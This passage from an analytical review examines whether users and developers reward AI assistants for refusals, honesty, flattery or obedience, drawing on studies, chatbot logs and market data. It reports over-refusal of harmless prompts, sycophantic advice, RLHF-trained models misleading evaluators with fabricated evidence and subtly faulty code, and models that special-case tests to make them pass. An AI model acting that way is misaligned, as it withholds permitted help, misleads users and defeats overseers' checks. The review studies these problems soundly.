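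The finding that people like full answers even with a malicious motive needs similar care, because participants only imagined the motive and the researchers had checked that no response contained anything harmful. The study therefore shows that people like having neutral questions answered. It is weaker evidence of how someone who really wanted help with a crime would react, or how everyone else would feel about a chatbot that gave that help.

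Zheng and colleagues also found a mismatch between these ratings and the way developers train assistants. The six reward models they tested, including GPT-4o acting as a judge, often scored partial compliance lowest, and several scored flat refusals highest when the prompt stated a malicious motive. Training on such scores may therefore produce the style of refusal that people like least. The nine assistants in the study seldom used partial compliance.

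### Refused and answered versions of the same prompt

Votes and ratings don't show whether users leave after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked for this in the logs of two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. People who send risky prompts are less likely to continue however the model responds, so simply comparing people whose requests were refused with everyone else overstates the effect of refusals. For the model Koala-13b, that comparison suggests that a refusal drives away 21 users in every hundred, while Kireyev estimates three.

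The method relies on the fact that language models choose their words partly at random. A model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another, much as if someone had tossed a coin to decide which user got the refusal. Kireyev proceeded as follows:

1. A language model labelled the first response in each conversation as a refusal or not.
2. Another program turned the user's first message into 1,024 numbers, chosen so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Kireyev added the score from OpenAI's moderation tool, and kept only prompts that scored above 0.01.
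3. The outcome was whether the user sent another message after the first response.
4. Using the prompt alone, statistical models predicted how likely the assistant was to refuse and how likely the user was to continue if it answered. They made each prediction without having trained on the conversation in question.
5. Kireyev compared what users did after a refusal with what the prediction said they would have done after an answer.

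Each conversation contributes one number to the estimate:

after a refusal: (Y − m) / p

after an answer: −[e / (1 − e)] · (Y − m) / p

Y is 1 if the user continued and 0 if not, m is the predicted chance of continuing after an answer, e is the predicted chance of a refusal, and p is the share of all conversations in which the model refused. The average of these numbers is the effect of a refusal on the users who received one.

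In Kireyev's example, a user asked GPT-4 Turbo for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, in which Mirabel hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The same prompt appears word for word in ten conversations, and the model refused it in nine. In one of those nine, the user left. The predicted chance that the user would continue after an answer was 0.293, and the model refused in 16.32% of all conversations, so that conversation contributes (0 − 0.293) / 0.1632, or −1.80, to the calculation.

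In the tenth conversation, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the episode and the user still left, which counts against the idea that refusals drove users away. With m at 0.371 and e at 0.497, that conversation contributes +2.24. The average over all 36,410 conversations is −0.134, a loss of 13.4 percentage points.

### How many people stopped

Kireyev had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 cases, each pairing one model with one set of conversations. The "risky" samples below contain only WildChat prompts above the 0.01 threshold. For the "general" samples, Kireyev drew ordinary WildChat traffic first and then applied the threshold.

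| Model and sample | Change in share continuing (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
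| GPT-4o-mini, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b, LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (base model), LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Refusals clearly drove users away in the first seven cases. Results for the other six are mixed. For GPT-4.1-mini, the data rule out any loss much above half a point, while for GPT-4o-mini on risky prompts, they are compatible with either no loss or a loss of 11 points. The loss fell from 17.4 to 9.8 points across the three GPT-4 releases, which may be progress, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure.

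The odd result for GPT-3.5 Turbo shows that continuing a conversation after a refusal may have little to do with satisfaction. In that sample, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty. Sending an empty message makes the model respond again, and it often then produced what it had just refused. Across all 13 cases, 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. Because users who stay to argue count as retained, Kireyev regards the measured losses as a minimum.

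The method assumes that nothing outside the measured features of the prompt influenced both the refusal and what the user did next. Kireyev calculated how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn each result. In six of the 13 cases, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. Both collections also come from free, research-oriented services, whose users are more likely than most to be testing the model.

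The logs show whether someone stopped writing in one conversation, but not whether they came back the next day or cancelled an account. Kireyev cites a 2020 study by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues of a banking chatbot, in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failure to make progress. That makes lasting damage from refusals plausible, though the chatbot was failing at banking tasks, not refusing requests on safety grounds.

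The method also doesn't work well for the requests that matter most to the argument about harmlessness. If a model nearly always refuses a prompt, there are few answered copies to compare. For this reason, Kireyev had to leave out Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of its risky prompts. The threshold is also so low that the "risky" prompts include a multiple-choice question about the facial nerve. The estimates therefore come largely from borderline requests, many of them harmless.

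### The cost across all conversations

Even if each refusal has a large effect, the effect on the whole product can be small, because most people seldom get one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the voting site, reports that the moderation tool flagged 3% of requests. *EvalTree* (2025) later found toxic instructions in 4.72% of a set of Arena conversations, and warned that the tool misses many.

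GPT-4o's general sample gives a rough idea of the scale. It contained 14,848 conversations, of which 540 began with a prompt above the threshold and a refusal. If each refusal lowered the chance of continuing by 7.6 points, the total loss is 540 × 0.076, or about 41 conversations that would otherwise have gone on. That is 0.28% of the sample, or one conversation in 360. Using the ends of the interval instead, the loss is between 0.1% and 0.5%. (This leaves out refusals later in a conversation, and any that followed a prompt below the threshold.)

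The Arena votes support a similar conclusion. If a model refused 2.7% of prompts on ethical grounds, and its win rate on those prompts were 37 points lower as a result, its overall win rate would fall by about one point. Most gaps between good and mediocre models are much larger.

The loss may be much higher than average among some users. If everyone affected belonged to the same 5% of users, such as crime novelists, that group's loss would be more than 5%, compared with 0.28% overall. Some products also attract many more risky prompts. In the GPT-4 Turbo sample of only such prompts, the November 2023 model refused 5,943 times in 36,410 conversations, and the same calculation gives a loss of 2.2%. The loss for a company that runs role-play or companion characters may be closer to that figure than to GPT-4o's.

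### Which refusals a company could do without

A company can avoid over-refusal without making its assistant less safe. In the Arena data, about three quarters of the votes that ethical refusals lost were on prompts the moderation tool had not flagged, which suggests that most of the losses came from over-refusal. The true share could be higher or lower, since the tool misses some harmful requests and flags some harmless fiction.

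Over-refusal happens because training a model to decline harmful prompts also makes it decline harmless prompts that resemble them. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tried to reduce it by changing how a small reasoning model reasons about requests. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the model for exploring the dangerous interpretation in its reasoning, and separately for ending with a safe answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness. The idea was that working out what the harmful reading would involve helps the model recognize requests it doesn't need to refuse.

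When they first added the rewards together and applied the sum to the whole response, the reasoning became more and more harmful, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the response solved this. The final model, with 1.5 billion parameters, balanced safety and over-refusal better than the other open models of its size and type that they tested, and was comparable to one with 7 billion. This is good evidence that some over-refusal results from flawed training and isn't necessary for safety, though they did not test whether users noticed the difference.

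In 2025, OpenAI introduced another approach, which it calls "safe completions". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case for them, which is that an assistant should address what the user needs and leave out the harmful details. For example, a worried householder might ask how burglars get past a certain kind of lock. A refusal wouldn't help, but a safe completion could explain that the lock is weak and recommend a better one, without describing how to open it. This approach resembles Zheng and colleagues' partial compliance, except that the assistant can be open about what it is leaving out.

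Better alignment can give the householder a good answer, but it can't avoid disappointing the burglar, because the refusal is meant to withhold that help. Companies have so far been willing to disappoint such users. When Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the models complied fully with 17% and partly with 4%. Most of the refusals gave an ethical reason, the kind that Arena voters penalized most.

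Companies adjust how often their models refuse. Kireyev found that GPT-4's March 2023 version refused 11% of the riskiest tenth of prompts, compared with 42% for the November version and 26% for the version from the following January. Dai and colleagues built a system that tracks refusals on more than 400 social issues, and found that it could detect unannounced changes in company policy. These changes don't show why a company made them. OpenAI might loosen a model because users were leaving, because the old refusals protected nobody, or for both reasons.

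### Products that refuse less

If customers wanted obedience above all, those with risky requests should move to models that grant them. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, found signs of this in votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They jointly modelled whether a user makes a risky request and which model's response the user prefers. Proprietary models refused more often than open ones but gave better responses, and still had larger market shares. Their refusals let weaker open models compete for the risky requests. The analysis suggests that proprietary models could gain even more of the market if every model had to follow the same refusal policy.

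So refusals send some demand elsewhere, but the loss does little harm to the better models. However, the shares come from votes on a free site, and a user who prefers an open model's response there may never bother to install one.

People can also obtain open models altered to stop them refusing. Download figures for these would be hard to interpret, because downloads are free, one person may try a dozen versions, and safety researchers need such models too. Some users will want them for harmful purposes and others because they are tired of over-refusal. A well-aligned assistant could meet only the second group's demand.

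Lipphardt (2026) compared major commercial models through their public chat pages and developer APIs, and found consistently tighter moderation on the chat pages. One possible reason is that developers can add their own filters, while a company's name is attached to everything its chat page produces. If so, companies moderate their chat pages more strictly to protect their reputations, whether or not users want it.

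### Who would pay for harmlessness

The people who react to a refusal are the ones whose request was refused, and they are the least likely to value it. Someone annoyed by a refusal may still want the assistant to refuse other people's requests. Pasch cites survey research by Kieslich and colleagues (2021) as showing that people generally support safeguards against harmful content, but those same people could still vote against nearly every refusal they receive.

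Meta withdrew Galactica and Microsoft limited Bing's chatbot, which suggests that companies see some commercial value in harmlessness. But much of the trouble with these products came from false or hostile answers to ordinary users, which an assistant that reliably followed instructions would also avoid.

A direct test would measure how much more, if anything, people would pay for an assistant that refuses clearly harmful requests than for an otherwise identical one that doesn't. Both would have to refuse harmless requests equally rarely, or the difference in price would mostly reflect that. The buyers should include parents and employers as well as people choosing for themselves, because someone who never makes a harmful request would notice no difference in their own use. The test would still miss some of the value, since many of the people a refusal protects, such as diners who would be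 misled by a fake review, are not buying an assistant.

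## Do users reward accurate answers or agreeable ones?

Honesty can disappoint users as much as a refusal to help with something harmful can, because an honest assistant admits when it doesn't know the answer and tells people when they are wrong. Users may well prefer a less honest assistant that invents an answer or flatters them, if they can't tell that it is doing so.

### Invented answers and admissions of ignorance

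Language models often make up an answer when they lack the facts, which researchers call hallucination. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer a made-up answer or an admission that the system can't answer. In February 2026 they showed 599 adults in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. The questions came from TruthfulQA, the test on which InstructGPT did better than GPT-3. Nearly three quarters of the participants used AI tools at least a few times a week.

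The researchers prepared the responses in advance with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each question had a true answer, a false one, and a refusal such as "I am unable to answer that question." The text appeared gradually, as if a model were writing it. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5, and also rated the accuracy of the true and false answers. They knew the answers came from AI, but the researchers did not tell them that some were deliberately false.

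One group saw nine true and nine invented answers. The other four groups also saw two or four refusals, with the remaining responses split equally between true and invented. Some refusals gave a reason, either that the system had found too little information or that the information conflicted. These are the average satisfaction ratings:

| Group | True answers | Invented answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
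| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason given | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with reasons | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason given | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with reasons | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Participants preferred true answers to invented ones, and invented answers to no answer. They could partly tell the two kinds of answer apart, rating the accuracy of the true ones at about 3.9 and the invented ones at about 3.1. Rare refusals were more acceptable to them when a reason was given, but with four refusals the improvement was so small that it could have been due to chance.

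Ratings like these would be a poor guide for training. Suppose a company rewarded a model with the scores from the group that saw two explained refusals. A correct answer scores 3.77, an invented one 2.99 and a refusal 1.91, so the model would get a higher reward for guessing than for refusing, even with no chance of being right. If users recognized every invented answer and gave it the lowest possible score, 1, guessing would still get a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right was above about 33%, because 0.33 × 3.77 + 0.67 × 1 is roughly 1.91.

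The low scores for refusals probably overstate how much people mind them. Participants answered the question "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?", and a refusal contains no answer to be satisfied with. After the session, they were almost neutral, at 3.03 out of 5, on whether they would rather get some answer from an AI system than none. They also had not chosen the questions, and a false answer had no consequences for them.

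The experiment also gave participants no reason to value the refusals. In every group, half of the answers the system gave were false, so a system that refused was no more reliable when it answered. Participants correctly rated its answers as no more accurate. Nahar and colleagues concluded that users do not automatically recognise caution as discernment, but the refusals in this experiment showed no discernment. An assistant that refused only when it would otherwise have made something up might earn more trust over time.

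Replacing two of the nine invented answers with explained refusals, and leaving the true ones alone, would still lower the average satisfaction rating by 0.12 points in the short run (2 × (2.99 − 1.91) / 18). It is also hard to make real models refuse so selectively. Nahar and colleagues cite a test by Bang and colleagues (2025) in which the Llama model that invented least when it answered also refused 57% of the questions that had an answer.

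Participants' overall opinion of the system did not differ between the five groups, which is the most encouraging result for a company. This measure combined 13 ratings, including trust, usefulness and whether the person intended to use the system in future. The exception was people who strongly dislike uncertainty. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than those that did. They were also worse than others at telling true answers from invented ones, so they had more need of honest refusals.

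### Advice that takes the user's side

Flattery can be harder to recognise than an invented fact. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied flattery in advice about personal conflicts. Their *Science* article, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, added a third experiment to the two in their 2025 preprint of the same title.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models take the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

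In two of the experiments, about 800 people each imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels, then read a response that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In one of the two, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the response. In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

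The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable version compared with the critical one, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| What participants rated | Imagined quarrel | Imagined quarrel, AI or human source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
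| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The agreeable adviser left people surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In their messages to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical response, compared with 50% after an agreeable one. In Gabriel's terms, the agreeable adviser satisfied people's preferences but probably harmed their interests, at least when they were in the wrong.

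The live chat is weaker evidence about accuracy than about agreement. Nobody knew who was right in the participants' conflicts, so a model told to condemn their behaviour could be just as inaccurate as one told to approve of it. A good adviser would have asked questions and perhaps found fault on both sides. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version for comparison, and say that people often took neutral responses as approval.

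People leaned towards using the critical model again, even after eight exchanges in which it was instructed to find their conduct morally unacceptable. In the live chat, the stated likelihood of returning was 13% higher for the agreeable model than for the critical one, which puts the critical model at roughly 4.7 out of 7. People stated these intentions straight after one conversation, and the researchers did not follow up to see who returned.

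Users don't seem to know when they are being flattered. Cheng and colleagues found that participants mentioned objectivity about as often when describing the agreeable model as when describing the critical one. Some called the agreeable model's advice "fair" or "free from bias". People trusted the advice less when they knew it came from AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

### Approval without correctness

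Training a model on human approval may increase approval without improving the model's answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models with 7 billion parameters, which were small for the time. One model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answer, and another wrote programs.

The researchers then asked people to judge work the models had produced before and after RLHF. For the passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code on test cases they had written themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

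| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

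The models' correctness barely improved. In the first row, evaluators did worse than if they had guessed at random between the two answers. After training, the question-answering model was more likely to defend a wrong answer with selective or fabricated evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators thought of.

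The evaluators could not check the argument properly in three minutes, because most people need far longer than that to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens. An expert with an afternoon to check it would be harder to mislead. But many users spend less than three minutes checking an answer, and the people who click a rating button may spend only seconds. Human feedback can also make answers more truthful, as it modestly did for InstructGPT, so the result depends on what raters can notice.

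Later work suggests that better detection of wrong answers would solve only part of the problem. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were trying to find the right answer and were misled, but Nahar and colleagues' participants doubted the invented answers and still preferred them to refusals. Kalai and colleagues (2026) argue that tests that score only accuracy also encourage models to guess, because admitting ignorance scores no higher than making a mistake.

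Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as responses that exploit the quirks of their human evaluators instead of improving. The brief is partly about an episode in which OpenAI made this mistake on a very large scale.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost any idea they shared. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

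OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it conceded that the model had been "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI had meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. The company said it trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that with this update it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

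A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

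Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's usual evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small share of users got the new version and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against these results. It went with the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

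The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in these tests were also more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. If so, the tests come close to isolating what users reward. But the update changed more than the amount of flattery, and a short test can't show whether people would have tired of the flattery.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), the company also decided it should test for personality problems as it would for any other safety risk.

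In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and many users protested. Some missed GPT-4o's warmth and said they had lost a companion, while others had built their work around it. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

### Who punished the flattery?

One way to read this history is that the market rewards an assistant for pleasing people rather than serving them. The April update was a success by the measures OpenAI was using, since users liked it and apparently came back more often. Cheng and colleagues' participants reacted the same way to agreeable advice, even though it probably made their judgement worse. A company that looked only at ratings and daily use would have had good reason to keep the update.

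OpenAI nevertheless withdrew it after three days, which supports the more hopeful view that dishonesty damages a company's reputation once people can see it. Willison (2025) called the fault "a big story" and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. Complaints and publicity are a likelier cause of the withdrawal than revenue, because three days is too short for lost subscriptions to have shown up clearly. OpenAI also cited risks to mental health, and may have acted out of concern for its users or fear of being held responsible for harm to them.

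This is good evidence that conspicuous flattery has negative consequences for a company, but poor evidence that those consequences come from paying customers. OpenAI gave no cancellation figures in its two accounts of the update, which affected the default model that people could use for free.

The backlash got rid of an extreme form of sycophancy, but it didn't extend to milder forms either, which were already common and which few users had noticed. The agreeable responses in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, released months before the update that caused the scandal. That version sided with people whom the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, yet it drew no comparable outcry. The agreeable model in the live chat also endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

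The August protest makes the hopeful reading harder to defend, because paying customers were asking for GPT-4o back. But they were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier, and people can miss a model's warmth without wanting it to agree with them. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the advice separately from its content. A friendly tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or were willing to make amends. A company could therefore satisfy much of the demand for warmth with an assistant that is both kind and honest.

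The evidence favours the first reading for ordinary use, where flattery is mild and people mistake it for fairness. Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to fix this, and they call for regulation, including audits before a model's release. In the 2025 preprint they also suggested that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, much as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. The hopeful reading depends on this assumption, which they did not test.

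### Answers that users can check

Users can punish a false answer only if they discover it is false. Some errors show up quickly, as when a programmer runs faulty code or a visitor given the wrong opening hours finds the museum closed. Others take years to discover or are never discovered. Someone whose assistant praised a weak business plan may blame the failure on bad luck, and someone whose assistant told them not to apologise to a friend won't learn how the friend would have responded. Cheng and colleagues point out that there is often no external fact to check this kind of flattery against.

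Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are examples, and their sellers can profit from seeming competent. Much of the advice people get from AI assistants is also a credence good. When users can easily check the answers, they will leave an inaccurate assistant whether or not they care about honesty, so these cases don't show whether customers pay for more than obedience.

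Users may miss errors even in answers they are able to check. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs they were judging, but wrote only two or three simple tests for each, while the benchmark used an average of 34 per problem. The training reward also came from simple tests, chosen to resemble the students' own, so the model could earn it without solving the whole problem. A customer who tested a faulty program this lightly would be satisfied at first and find the error later, perhaps after other people had come to depend on the program.

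Timing also matters, because users usually give a thumbs-up before they have acted on the answer, so the rating reflects how good the answer looked. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should help with errors that users later discover, like the museum's opening hours. It would do little in cases like the friend who never got an apology, because the user may stay satisfied indefinitely.

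Chatterji and colleagues found that people ask ChatGPT for information or advice far more often than for code, so these difficulties affect a large share of what people use assistants for. Users can nearly always tell whether an assistant followed their instructions, because they know what they asked for. Someone who wanted a two-paragraph summary in French can see at a glance that it has two paragraphs and is in French. To check its accuracy, they would have to read the original, which they were hoping to avoid.

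## Do professional buyers pay for obedience or for ability?

Developers and firms can often catch errors that an ordinary user would miss. Many pay for each token, run the same job thousands of times, and can try two models on it before choosing. Their spending should therefore be better evidence of what makes an assistant worth paying for than a user's thumbs-up. But it is hard to tell from their spending whether they are paying for obedience or ability, because the models that follow instructions best are usually good at the work too.

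### What OpenAI and Anthropic advertised

When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, instruction-following was one of its three main selling points, along with coding and the handling of long texts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* describes an internal test based on the kinds of instruction that developers said mattered most to them: keeping to a format, avoiding forbidden behaviour, taking steps in a fixed order, including required content, ranking results, and saying so when the model couldn't answer. On the hard prompts, GPT-4.1 scored 49%, compared with 29% for GPT-4o.

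Admissions of ignorance are a surprising item on this list, since the participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment rated them so low. OpenAI's example is an instruction to give out the support team's email address if the model doesn't know the answer. A firm that answers customers' questions has to deal with the complaints when an answer is wrong, so it has a reason to want this behaviour that someone rating a single answer does not. Some of the honesty that firms buy therefore comes from the assistant following their instructions. This fits the narrow claim, because the firm decides when the assistant should admit ignorance, although the firm's customers benefit too.

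In its guide to GPT-4.1, OpenAI also promised developers "closer and more literal instruction following". Early testers had noticed how literal the model was, and OpenAI advised developers to write explicit, specific prompts. In Gabriel's terms, this moves the model from following intentions towards following instructions. Many chat users would be annoyed at having to spell out what they meant each time, but a developer can write the instruction once, test it, and use it for every request.

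Six early customers supplied results for OpenAI's announcement:

| Customer | Work tested | Result for GPT-4.1 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | Coding | Score 60% higher | GPT-4o |
| Qodo | Reviewing code | Better suggestion in 55% of cases | Other leading models |
| Blue J | Difficult tax questions | 53% more accurate | GPT-4o |
| Hex | Database queries | Nearly twice as good | Not stated |
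| Thomson Reuters | Reviewing several legal documents | Accuracy 17% better | GPT-4o |
| Carlyle | Finding data in long financial documents | 50% better | Not stated |

The seller chose these examples, and three of the six compare the new model with an older OpenAI model. Windsurf's test is the closest to a customer's real decision, because its scores correlate strongly with how often programmers accept a code change on first review. Qodo's is the only stated comparison with rivals. It used 200 proposed code changes. If each was one comparison without ties, the margin of error is about 7 points, and the result is compatible with no advantage.

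GPT-4.1 was also more capable than GPT-4o, so we can't tell from the customers' results which improvement helped them. OpenAI credited Blue J's gain both to the model's better understanding of complex regulations and to its ability to follow detailed instructions. The rate of unrequested edits to code, which fell from 9% to 2% in OpenAI's internal tests, comes closest to measuring obedience alone. A programmer who asked for one repair and got three other changes has to review them all, even if each is done well.

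OpenAI's withdrawal of an older model, GPT-4.5, suggests that there is a limit to what buyers will pay for obedience. GPT-4.5 matched or beat GPT-4.1 on all five instruction-following tests in the announcement, but OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API. It said GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost and with less delay. Developers had paid $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $2 for GPT-4.1. However, GPT-4.5 was also much worse on one important software engineering test, and OpenAI may have wanted the computing power for other things. The decision is better evidence of what OpenAI found worth selling than of what each buyer would have paid.

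A month later, Anthropic advertised a different kind of obedience when it announced that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. For example, if a programmer asks for a change that makes a failing test pass, a model can write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. This meets the literal request but leaves the fault in place. A model that does this less often is more likely to do what the buyer meant, which is worth money to anyone who would otherwise have to find the fault later.

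Buyers could not easily check Anthropic's figure, which depends on the tasks the company chose. In September 2025 the company corrected its published results for one related test, "Claude Code Impossible Tasks", according to the changelog of its *System Card* (2025). The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but it also shows why someone else should check a seller's measurements of its own model's honesty.

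### What developers' spending shows

The main independent evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one API. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, combined OpenRouter's public records with data on firms that use Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They measured ability with the Intelligence Index, a combined score on eight benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

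Developers don't simply buy the cheapest model of a given ability. Open models, which anyone may download and host, cost about 87% less than closed models with similar scores, but their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 25% to 45% between January and August 2025, then fell back to 25% by December. In their paper's introduction, Demirer and colleagues put the share consistently below 30%, which conflicts with these figures. They suggest that the scores may miss important differences in capability, or that buyers may distrust open models because of their brands, privacy or customer support. One such difference in capability could be how easily a model can be directed, but the data can't confirm this.

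Developers don't simply buy the most capable model either. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on the index, but models scoring 0.6 or less processed about 90% of tokens. The models used for programming had an average score of 0.51, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. For many jobs, buyers seem to want a model that is capable enough and see little reason to pay for more ability.

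That threshold has been rising, with the median token's score going from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. In a passage from the study's 2026 journal version that appears in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the researchers conclude that firms are upgrading to more capable models as prices fall, not just buying the same intelligence for less. This is good evidence that ability matters to professional buyers, but it doesn't rule out that obedience matters too, since newer models usually also follow instructions better.

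The strongest hint that buyers want something other than benchmark ability comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study that the joint paper replaced, compared it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers continued to use Claude more, even though it cost $3 per million tokens to Gemini's $1.25 and scored 60% on a coding benchmark without its reasoning mode, compared with Gemini's 73%. Fradkin wondered whether Claude had better "vibes" for coding, but also mentioned its brand and its integration with coding tools. Also, his data ended less than three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, and Google limited how much developers could use the free version.

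Developers also switched between Claude models more readily than they left Claude. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, with little visible effect on other companies' models. One possible reason is that some of what developers learn over months of directing Claude would be no use to them with another model. If so, steerability depends partly on what the buyer has learned, and customers may stay even when a rival is just as easy for a newcomer to direct. Nobody has tested this explanation against the simpler one that these buyers considered Claude the best at coding.

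Such loyalty has limits. Anthropic's models led programming use on OpenRouter until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap coding model, in late August 2025. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had been released as of February that year. Larger firms may switch models less often. On Azure, about half of firms used only one model in a given month in mid-2025, and most of the others concentrated more than 90% of their usage on one.

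In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied how long OpenRouter's customers keep using a model. They work for OpenRouter and its investor, the venture capital firm a16z, so they have an interest in presenting the market as healthy. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. Customers who started later left faster. The researchers think the early customers had found the first model able to do a particular job, built their systems around it, and had little reason to change.

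They suggest that the breakthroughs behind this might have been "reasoning fidelity or tool-use stability". The first is closer to ability, while the second partly involves following instructions, because a model has to send commands to other programs in exactly the form they accept. But the researchers had no access to the text of prompts or answers. They inferred breakthroughs mainly from customers staying, which could also happen if early adopters were more committed.

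### What buyers do when only the price differs

Aubakirova and colleagues describe demand as relatively insensitive to price. Across models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price is associated with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This comparison is misleading because more expensive models are often better, which hides the effect of price on use.

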